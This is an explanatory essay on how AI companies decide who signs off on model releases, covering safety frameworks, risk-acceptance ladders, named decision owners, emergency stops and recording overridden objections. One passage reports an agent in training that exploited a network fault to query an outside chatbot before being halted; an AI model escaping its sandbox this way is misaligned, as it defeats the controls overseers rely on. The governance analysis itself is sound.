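OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 keeps these acts mostly separate. For a release that might reach one of its capability thresholds, OpenAI sets out roughly these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how to interpret them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, finds that it hasn't, or asks for deeper research.
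3. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk, and any notable limits of the information.
4. The group recommends release, requests more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and suggests alternatives. It gives leadership its rationale.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk.
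6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

It would be easy to credit the committee with the power to reverse, but the framework gives that power to the board.

The group can't block a release by withholding its view (the framework's word is "filibuster"), since leadership may decide without it. This is defensible, because otherwise a group with no responsibility for the outcome could stop a release by never finishing its review. But a release can then go ahead with no advice, so the record needs a place to note this and the reason.

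The group also depends on the people it advises, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so "the group recommended release" could mean that the chair did. A record should list the members who took part and show whether the chair had to make the final decision.

OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI doesn't promise to document the chief executive's reasoning. This makes little difference when the chief executive follows the group's advice, since the group's reasoning can explain both decisions. When the chief executive rejects the advice, the file could contain a careful argument for delaying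 a model but no explanation of why it was released. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments partly fills this gap, but doesn't cover models it withholds.

The residual risk in this process also covers only severe harm in the three areas the framework tracks. The invented company's 144 incidents and its stored messages would fall far below that level, so an approval under the framework alone wouldn't show that anyone had accepted them.

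Since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, anyone citing the process in a record should give the edition and date.

### OpenAI's additional framework and stage reviews

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It explains how the company intends to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

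The new framework commits OpenAI to documenting a justification for accepting a model's systemic risks, in wording close to Measure 7.2 of the Code. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, outside experts. The framework doesn't name the person who signs the justification, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on how OpenAI governs deployment.

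OpenAI's framework divides responsibility by territory. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the most capable models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. Two boards therefore oversee a model released in both places. The framework gives the Irish board no explicit power to reverse a decision, so a record should state what each board received, when, and what it could have done in response.

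In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described approvals that begin long before release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions at each stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check them, but a reader can't assume that it looked at any particular review.

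The approver accepts a different risk at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff begin to use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's conduct, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. Evidence that the isolation worked would do little to show that this second stage is safe, so the move needs new tests and a new signature. External deployment adds users who deliberately try to cause harm.

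OpenAI also wants approval to be ongoing during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The November process calls for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and slows releases, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. Until the documents meet OpenAI's standard for a safety case, "training safety assessment" would be a more accurate label for them in a decision record.

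The advisory group has more power over disclosing incidents than over releases. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree about publishing it, the group decides. The same members may therefore appear as advisers in one record and deciders in another.

### Outside assessors

Outsiders can confirm evidence without approving anything. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the firms' access to unfinished models, source code, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

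Apollo is to have six people working within OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo's publication terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include a useful kind of signature, OpenAI's formal attestation. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the finding or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

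Whoever signs an attestation of this kind vouches for a fact and leaves the conclusions to Apollo. A company could also use such attestations internally. For example, an engineer who told the safety committee that the monitors catch half of all misuse would either sign that statement or be recorded as having declined to.

The reported terms cover access and publication. thezvi considers them weaker than Altman's earlier pledge to have evaluators with access like that of employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues made a more basic complaint in October: as far as they could see, no laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. Until that changes, a release record should list an assessor's name on its evidence line.

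### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's process centers on periodic Risk Reports, which version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced on 24 February 2026. Version 3.2, from 29 April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Version 3.3, from 26 May, refined the rules for updates on individual models between reports.

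The Trust has a say in who the reviewers are, but not in their findings. This power still matters because a company that chose its own reviewers freely could pick lenient ones. But "Approved by the Trust" would be badly ambiguous in a record, because a reader might think the Trust had accepted the risk.

Anthropic doesn't say in its public list of amendments who approves an ordinary Risk Report. Under the second version of the policy, which the current one replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) decided whether to proceed and shared the decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Under the current policy, a decision in which marginal risk plays a major role needs approval at a higher level. Any release record that relies on a Risk Report should therefore give the report's date, the policy version,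 and the names and roles of the people who approved the report.

A periodic report also doesn't cover models released after it is signed. Suppose a report signed in February covers five models, and a sixth comes out in April. If the February signature is the only one, nobody has accepted the sixth model's risk, even if that model is similar to the others. An update between reports can supply the missing assessment, but the release still needs its own decision and signature. The record should cite both the update and the signed decision, so that a reader can tell whether the assessment came before the release.

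In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its policy on reporting violations, adding a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches. That could help someone who suspects the wrong person signed but isn't ready to make a formal complaint.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies accountability as a common element of companies' policies, meaning internal and external oversight that encourages a developer to carry out its policy. The arrangements differ a good deal. The table compares Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework as they stood in February 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the table is a guide to the different designs, and anyone making a record now should consult the current text.

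| Company | What goes to the approver | Who approves | What the approver judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A safety case for each critical capability level the model has reached | The "appropriate" corporate governance body, such as one of several safety and compliance councils | Whether the safety case is adequate for general release |
| Microsoft | Capability assessments before and after safeguards, with a recommendation | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Whether the safeguards are adequate and the benefits outweigh the residual risk |
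| Meta | An assessment of residual risk, after review by research or product teams and others as needed | A leadership team | Whether to approve the release, require more safeguards or ask for more information |

Microsoft comes closest to requiring a trade-off, because its officers have to consider whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's approver could find a safety case adequate without comparing the release with anything else. None of the three texts names an individual, and "leadership team" could cover a dozen people. The decision record has to include the names and, for Google DeepMind, the reason that council was the appropriate one.

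### Matching rank to risk

An older model settles in advance how senior the signatory must be. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's system safety standard of 2012, sorts each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and its probability. Together these give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
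| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rank of the person who must accept a risk depends on the combined level, although people often summarise the standard as tying rank to severity. A separate department instruction assigns the ranks. The programme manager may accept Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the acquisition executive of the military service or agency concerned accepts High ones. The person with the right authority has to accept a known risk before the system exposes people to it, and must accept the revised risk if experience later shows that it is greater.

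An AI company could copy the ladder fairly easily. Its head of product might accept Low and Medium risks, its head of safety Serious ones, and its chief executive High ones after telling the board. The team under pressure to launch would then be unable to approve the most dangerous releases itself.

The weak point is the probability estimate. The standard's suggested boundary between "occasional" and "remote" is one chance in a thousand over the life of an item. Suppose a company's testers put the chance that its model contributes to a fatal attack somewhere between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. A catastrophic risk is High at 1 in 500, so the chief executive must decide whether to accept it, but Serious at 1 in 5,000, so the head of safety can accept it. Anyone who wants to avoid involving the chief executive therefore has a motive to choose the lower estimate. A sensible rule is to use the higher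 risk level whenever the plausible range crosses a boundary. The people who estimate the probability should also not work for the person who would sign at the lower level.

A matrix like this rates each hazard separately, so twenty Medium risks could each get a manager's signature without anyone senior seeing them together. It also can't show that treating one hazard makes another worse, which is the central problem when obligations conflict. The ladder is therefore a good way to decide who signs, provided the level is based on the worst risk in the option as a whole, including its effects on other duties.

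The standard requires a representative of the system's users to formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. AI companies' approval chains mostly lack this step. In the invented company, no one signs the form on behalf of the 2 million people whose messages it will store. An elected panel of customers would be hard to organise in time for each release. A privacy officer with the right to refuse concurrence is more practical, although an employee is an imperfect substitute for the people affected.

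### One named owner or a committee

A committee brings more expertise to a decision than one person can, and an executive will usually find it harder to pressure six people than one. But a committee also makes it harder to hold any one member responsible, because if a release goes badly, each can say that the others seemed content.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording a named person as the owner of every consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The owner couldn't be a committee, a job title or "the organisation". The record would also show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The owner would have to be senior enough for naming them to be meaningful, and the company couldn't replace them to erase the trail. The public would get a summary with the owner's name.

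The proposal extends the same requirement to decisions made before a release, such as which training environments the company filtered and which incidents it classed as minor. These may leave little to decide by the time a model is ready. The chief executive could not reasonably sign hundreds of them, so a company adopting the proposal would need something like the military ladder to determine who signs each one.

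The obvious objection to having one person sign is that it invites scapegoating. An AI failure may result from a rushed schedule, a missing test and a badly designed monitor, each the work of a different team. If only one person signed, the company can dismiss that person and change nothing else. Signers who foresee this will also sign whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves raise a version of this problem, using the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

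Proponents of naming an owner reply that the name is there to keep responsibility for a decision from being lost in a committee, and that one person shouldn't carry the blame for an institution's failure. A serious bad outcome would lead to a public review of both the decision and the conditions in which the owner made it. Reviewers would ask whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, so the owner could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Proponents accept that judging the process reduces the problem without solving it, and that a complex failure won't always trace back to one decision or one person.

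That answer is good, but it depends on a review that the company may never hold, or may hold under the direction of the people who set the schedule. The proposal also lacks direct evidence that named owners make better decisions. It rests on analogies with surgeons, pilots and auditors, and on theories of accountability, which the paper concedes don't establish that its measures will work. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

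For most releases, a committee should advise and one person should accept the risk. Decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), are a better case for two signatures, either of which can stop the release. To protect the owner as well as the reader, the acceptance can describe the power the owner had:

> I choose option B for 12 weeks. I accept an expected 144 serious incidents and the storage of 2 million people's messages for 30 days. I had the authority to choose the six-week delay instead. I did not set the launch date.

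If the last two sentences would be false, the wrong person is signing.

### Conditions and expiry dates

Approvals often come with conditions, and "approved subject to security review" is the kind that goes wrong. It doesn't say whether the review must finish before the launch, who decides that the result is good enough, or what happens if it isn't. Like a revisit condition, it needs a test, a deadline and a named person, and it also needs a consequence if it fails. For option B, the entry might read:

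> Before launch, the privacy officer must confirm that staff can open a stored message only after an automated flag. If she has not confirmed this by noon on 3 March, the launch does not go ahead.

The person who confirms the condition shouldn't be the one whose launch depends on it. If the condition proves impossible to meet, the owner has to sign a new decision, because the company would then be accepting a risk that the first decision excluded.

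A release continues if its review date passes unnoticed, but somebody has to act to keep it going once its approval expires. OpenAI's six-monthly check on whether to update a model report under the EU rules is a review. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI agent to have an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it, and a named owner who writes a one-line purpose for it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though they warn that it was run for a vendor of control tools and is only a rough guide.

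Letting approval for an entire release expire can be dangerous when people depend on the system. If approval for option B expired after week 12, the invented company might have to return 2 million people to a model that causes 40 incidents a week. It would be safer to let only the permission to store messages expire, at the end of week 6, when the better safeguards should be ready. Storage would then stop unless the chief executive signed again, with current figures for misuse. A reminder to discuss storage would be weaker, because storage would continue if people forgot about it.

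### Delegation

The head of an organisation can't sign everything, and OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to designate someone else to make the final decisions, without restricting who that can be. In principle, the chief executive could choose the person responsible for the product's revenue, who would then be accepting the risk of a launch they also wanted.

Rosenbacke and colleagues mention power of attorney in connection with agents, but it is also a good model for delegation between people. It is written, names the person, sets limits and can be withdrawn. A release record should include the date of the delegation, the highest risk level it covers, and whether the delegate may pass it on. It should also state whether the chief executive saw the decision before launch. The chief executive remains answerable for the choice of delegate and the limits, even when the delegate answers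 for the decision itself.

Holidays and resignations need a rule as well. If the owner leaves in week 3 of a 12-week approval, the revisit conditions still name somebody who no longer works there, and an alert may go to a mailbox nobody reads. The successor should sign for the remaining risk within a few days of taking over, or record that she wants to reopen the decision.

### Emergency approval

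In an emergency, the rules for stopping a system should differ from the rules for releasing one. A mistaken stop usually costs money and annoys customers, though the harm can be worse if hospitals rely on the system, while a mistaken release may do irreversible harm. A fairly junior person should therefore be able to order a stop alone. An emergency release should require less paperwork beforehand than a normal one, but a signer who is at least as senior.

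An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why the authority to order a stop matters as much as the technology for carrying it out. An agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The published times don't show how much of the September delay came from deciding to stop and how much from carrying out the decision. The new control removes most of the delay in carrying out a decision, but to remove the delay in deciding, the person on duty must be able to give the order without finding an executive.

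OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly. The Safety Advisory Group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The framework doesn't list which parts of the ordinary record people may postpone. A company should decide this beforehand, because under pressure any part of the record can seem postponable.

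Suppose the invented company discovers that a filter is letting through instructions for serious fraud, and that a replacement is ready but only half tested. The duty executive could approve the replacement for 72 hours by recording the fault, the tests done, the tests skipped and her name. The usual owner would then have three days to sign a full record or remove the new filter. Anything written after the launch should carry the date it was written. The company should also count these approvals, because a team that needs one every fortnight is using the emergency procedure routinely.

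## Whether to record the considerations that were overridden

Before the invented company's chief executive signed for option B, a privacy engineer objected to its plan to store users' messages for 30 days. She thought seven would be enough. The chief executive disagreed and approved the release. For most releases, it is better to include an argument like hers in the decision record with a written answer, and to keep the objector's name in a separate file. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave the argument out because it would prove that the company knew about the problem.

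### What later readers can do with the entry

Readers can't judge a trade-off if they see only one side of it. If a record says only that messages are stored to prevent misuse, for example, readers may find this convincing because they don't know that a much shorter storage period might have prevented nearly as much.

The entry also helps staff see what to watch after the decision. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for gun violence and attack planning. About eight months later, its owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Claims Journal (2026), families' lawsuits claim that an internal safety team had recommended referring the chat logs to the police, and that company leaders vetoed this and deactivated the account. OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police but did not (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents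 of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026).

This decision concerned one user rather than a release, but it involved a conflict of duties. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, quotes the company's threshold for contacting the police as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI also said that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

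The shooter later opened a second account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it learned of this only after the shooting. An entry for the overridden recommendation could have noted the remaining risk that the same person might return under another account and made somebody responsible for checking, though nobody can know whether that would have worked.

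A good entry can also protect the people who made the decision. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry does something else. In 1932, for example, a court found against a tugboat owner who had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that recorded this kind of comparison before release is in a better position than one that has to reconstruct it from memory.

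Kierans and colleagues rely partly on research into nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. That is fairly weak evidence about how a jury would treat an AI company. They make a stronger case against the alternative, citing a study of Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued.

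### What an outweighed duty still requires

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the standard account of outweighed duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He called a duty "prima facie" if a person must fulfil it unless a stronger one conflicts with it. For example, someone may rightly break a promise in order to help a person in distress. Ross thought the promise still counted afterwards, so the person who broke it should feel some compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the person who had relied on it.

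In his 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency*, Bernard Williams contrasted conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief. When people discover that two of their beliefs contradict each other, they give up the false one and have nothing to regret. Williams argued that choosing one duty over another doesn't show that the other was a mistake, so someone who acts for the best can reasonably regret what they left undone.

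People ordinarily accept that an organisation can have something to repair even if, as one objection points out, it chose the best available option and did nothing wrong. A hospital that cancels a routine operation to treat an emergency still has to rebook the patient, and nobody treats the new appointment as an admission of fault. A company can likewise make up for an obligation it overrode, whether or not it can feel regret.

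In practice, an outweighed duty usually leaves an organisation with some of these tasks:

- reduce the shortfall as far as the chosen option allows;
- tell the people affected, and apologise if they had relied on a promise;
- repair any harm that results;
- return to meeting the duty in full once the reason for overriding it has gone.

An apology on its own is a late and limited remedy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised over Tumbler Ridge in April 2026, about a week before a group of lawsuits described by Michigan Public (2026). The duties that might have prevented harm, such as continuing to watch for the user, applied much earlier. A record should therefore list what remains to be done about a consideration that was outweighed, and mark it as "overridden" rather than "resolved", which would suggest that nothing remains.

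### Discovery and the Ford Pinto

The most serious argument against the entry concerns discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. A decision record would be an obvious document to request. If it shows that staff warned of a danger and the company went ahead, a plaintiff can use it to prove that the company knew of the danger. The court may then award punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant, on top of compensation.

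The classic case is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, another car hit it from behind, and its fuel tank caught fire. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. To win punitive damages, he had to show that Ford had acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of others, meaning that it knew the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them.

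Much of the proof came from Ford's own files. Its crash tests had punctured the tank at 21 miles an hour. Engineers had signed off their parts of the car to supervisors, who signed off to their superiors, and the test results had gone up the same chain. A report for a meeting in April 1971 recommended delaying protective devices that cost $4 to $8 a car from 1974 to 1976, which would save Ford $20.9 million. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge ordered a new trial unless he accepted $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the result.

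The company's cautious lawyer could draw two lessons from this. First, the court had to infer that one vice president attended the April meeting, and a signed decision record would have settled the point against Ford. Second, Ford complained that the jury instructions let plaintiffs attack almost any design decision, because a safer design is nearly always possible. A list of rejected options would show plaintiffs that safer design.

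However, leaving out the objections would have done little to help Ford. The damaging papers were test reports, cost studies and a product review, which a carmaker can hardly do without. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, also testified about what the managers knew, and said Ford had forced him to retire early for speaking out on safety. Ford blamed absences and poor work, but the court held that the circumstances of his departure were relevant to malice, so removing him had given the plaintiffs more evidence.

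Ford's reasons were the larger problem. It had evidence of a serious defect and cheap ways to fix it, but it delayed the fixes to save money. The invented company would be giving up some privacy to prevent other harm, which is much easier to defend, though a jury could still decide that it had weighed the two badly. If a company's lawyers think its written reasons would look terrible in court, that is a reason to reconsider the decision.

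### Legal privilege and its limits

Copying a lawyer on a release record is unlikely to make it privileged, because companies normally keep such records to run the business. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that this can include what employees tell a company's lawyers, but the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. A separate rule protects material that a party prepares for litigation.

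In October 2025 a magistrate judge rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims over most of the internal documents that publishers and authors had requested in copyright suits, because they didn't qualify as legal advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that the documents included workplace chat messages and emails about training and the deletion of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the same judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's private journal.

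A privileged record is also a poor defence, because a company generally can't use a privileged document to defend itself while withholding related ones. It makes more sense to write two documents. The lawyers' assessment of the company's liability can stay privileged, while the decision record contains the options, facts and reasons, without legal opinions.

Avoiding written records altogether creates a different legal risk. In a court filing in February, OpenAI (2026) accused Elon Musk and his companies of using disappearing messages to avoid preserving relevant documents. It asked the court to treat their inadequate answers about this as admissions. Companies have to preserve relevant documents once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a judge may penalise those that don't. The rules differ outside the United States, so a company should get local legal advice before deciding how to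 keep its records.

### Lawsuits over AI releases

Several lawsuits against AI developers concern the decision to release a product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Dataconomy reported that his parents updated their lawsuit to allege that competitive pressure led OpenAI to cut safety testing and rush out GPT-4o in May 2024. A complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025) similarly alleges that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, knowingly accelerated the launch and bypassed safety protocols.

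A court would have to test these allegations. To answer them, OpenAI would want to show which tests it had planned, which it shortened, who objected and why it thought the remaining tests were enough. A dated record could establish this in a few pages, but it could also prove the plaintiffs right. In the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, Twomey quoted a lawyer on another suit against OpenAI, who said that an institutional decision by a person with full information is "significantly harder to defend".

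A case against Meta suggests that objections recorded mainly in emails can become public through litigation. New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal messages about the company's AI companions and released them in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicated that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to the companions despite safety staff's warnings that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. In an exchange quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted.

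*Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens* (Gairola, 2026) reports Meta's reply that the documents painted a "flawed and inaccurate picture". That may be true, since a few emails seldom contain the whole argument. But a company in this position needs stronger evidence to show the court, and an explanation written at the time of the decision is more convincing than one from its press office two years later. If the company left the objections out of its formal record, it probably left out its answers to them too, but the objections are still in the emails.

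Meta later lost the wider case. According to Fortune (2026), the state presented internal documents during a six-week trial. In March 2026, the jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of a state consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The suit also covered misleading safety claims and addictive design on Meta's platforms, so the verdict doesn't show how much the chatbot messages mattered to the jury.

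### Silence, self-protection and hazardous detail

Even if the legal risk is acceptable, staff may stop writing things down or stop objecting. *Accountability Capture*, the survey of record-keeping described earlier, found that some employees already evade records. Companies may also discourage record-keeping. A former Meta researcher, Jason Sattizahn, claimed that the company's legal team had interfered with internal research on youth safety, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Such interference would reduce both the evidence available to plaintiffs and the company's knowledge of its own products.

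A form can't entirely remove this fear. It helps if employees can tell someone outside the launch team their objection, and that person writes it down for them to correct. They also need some sign that objecting is worth the trouble. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who also propose named decision owners, would have companies publish the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. If the number is zero every year, employees will conclude that objecting doesn't change decisions.

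The opposite problem is the employee who objects to everything. "I have concerns about safety" takes little effort to write and gives the employee some protection if a release goes wrong. To discourage this, the company can ask objectors for a claim that could turn out to be false and a change that would satisfy them. The privacy engineer might claim that seven days of messages would reveal at least 90% of the misuse that 30 days would. The company can list a vague concern in one line without answering it in full. A specific objection may be right even if its author seems to be protecting herself, so reviewers shouldn't dismiss it for that reason.

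Some objections contain hazardous detail. If an engineer reports that a filter fails when a user phrases a request in a certain way, the entry could help an attacker who obtains it. The phrasing belongs in a restricted annex, while the main entry gives the subject, the severity and the name of the person who controls access. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same principle to classified programmes, where they allow a record's contents to be secret but not its existence.

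Finally, the deciders may invent their reasons after the decision, or add an objection to the file when it can no longer affect the outcome. A late objection is harder to notice because it makes the deciders look open-minded. Recording separate times for the objection, the answer and the signature makes both problems easier to detect, since an objection entered four minutes before the signature can't have been considered properly.

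### When having to explain improves thinking

Reasons recorded honestly and on time may still have had no effect on the decision. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on what happens when people expect to justify their judgments to others. They asked, among other things, whether this expectation changes how people think or only what they say they think.

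Research has found that people tend to think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about how they reach the decision rather than about any particular result. If people know what the audience wants to hear, the easiest response is to agree. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they mostly look for arguments to defend it.

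These conditions are hard to meet. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability have no beneficial effect on judgment and that some make it worse. According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability can strengthen a bias when the biased choice is the easiest to justify. This could affect the invented release, because option B is a compromise between full release and delay, and compromises are often easy to defend. The deciders should therefore check that B is better on the figures and doesn't merely look moderate.

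Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and managers may behave differently. In the *Do the Right Thing* experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. That fits Tetlock's earlier theory, summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, that people generally want the approval of those who hold them to account.

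A company can meet some of the conditions fairly easily. It can tell the decision-makers at the start that they will have to answer each serious objection in writing before anyone signs. It can also have someone outside the launch team read the answers, and choose that person only after the decision, so that nobody can write to please a particular reader. The chief executive is a poor choice because everyone usually knows whether the chief executive wants to launch.

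The reader's attitude matters as well. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists some ways that audiences for intelligence analysts can differ, such as their rank, how adversarial they are and whether they tolerate dissent. These differences can combine in too many ways to assume that a result from one setting will hold in another. A company that adopts written answers should treat them as a reasonable bet and check whether any decisions change.

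### Five ways to record a lost argument

Companies can record an overridden consideration in several forms, and some work well together:

| Form | What a later reader learns | Protection for the objector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | Only the reasons that prevailed | Depends on what remains in emails | The company has no contemporary answer to produce |
| Anonymous summary | The subject of the objection | Good in a large team | The deciders can soften it |
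| Full entry with a written answer | The objection, why it lost and what remains to be done | Good if someone else keeps the name | It takes time, and a plaintiff may use it |
| Separate dissenting statement | The argument in the objector's own words | Poor, because style and detail can identify the author | Nobody has to answer it |
| Disagreement log | Which disputes recur and which remain open | Good | Each line is too short to explain a decision |

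The full entry is the best default for most serious objections. Objectors should also be able to attach a statement if they think the entry misrepresents them. The anonymous summary suits the public version. "No entry" is right for points that nobody considered relevant, since recording every passing worry will make it hard to find the two or three that could have changed the decision.

The least familiar form is the disagreement log, which Mushkani (2026) proposes in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* for cities that use AI to assess streets and public spaces. In a study in Montréal, residents first rated photographs of streets individually, then discussed them in small groups and gave a group rating. People sometimes reinterpreted the criteria or noticed different things, so the group ratings weren't simply averages of the individual ones. The researchers recorded the reasons and the remaining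 disagreements.

A release committee could copy the order of these steps. If each member writes down a view before the meeting, the log can show who was persuaded and what the discussion left unsettled. Members should also be able to answer "I can't tell". In another part of the research, residents compared pairs of AI-generated images of public spaces and chose neither in 1,100 of 2,100 comparisons. Mushkani treats such answers as evidence that the comparison can't support a clear ranking.

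Under the proposal, disagreements that remain after discussion limit what the city may do with the system. For example, the city shouldn't combine disputed criteria into a single score. Suppose the invented company's committee can't agree whether the monitors catch half of all misuse. The company could admit no new users until somebody has measured the catch rate, which would give both sides a reason to settle the disagreement. But if every disagreement could restrict a release, one stubborn member could delay it indefinitely, so each restriction needs an end date and a person with the power to lift it. The Montréal studies show that such disagreements are common, but they didn't test whether a log improves a city's decisions.

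### Protecting the objector and naming the decider

Rosenbacke and colleagues would record the name of anyone who overrode a warning, but would keep the objectors' names with an independent supervisor so that junior staff could object without risking their careers. They model this on the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished.

Naming managers but not their critics is reasonable, even if managers find it unfair, because managers had the power to choose differently, which critics usually lacked. Managers also don't need to know who made an argument to answer it well. A critic's expertise and conflicts of interest can matter, though, so the person who keeps the names should add a line such as "works on privacy, no stake in a competing product" where this wouldn't reveal the critic's identity.

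Few companies have an independent supervisor, so the invented company might give the names to its company secretary or to the chair of its board committee. Neither can promise complete secrecy. A court may order the company to disclose a name, and if the company has only one privacy engineer, people will guess who objected. The company should tell objectors this before they decide whether to file, and it should let those who prefer to sign their objections do so.

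The record should give the decider's role as well as their name. According to OPB, the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the safety team's recommendation. A reader would judge a refusal to call the police differently if it came from a privacy lawyer than if it came from the people responsible for the company's image.

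### The privacy entry for option B

The invented company's entry might look like this, assuming that the release begins on 4 March and that no law or contract forbids the storage:

| Field | Entry |
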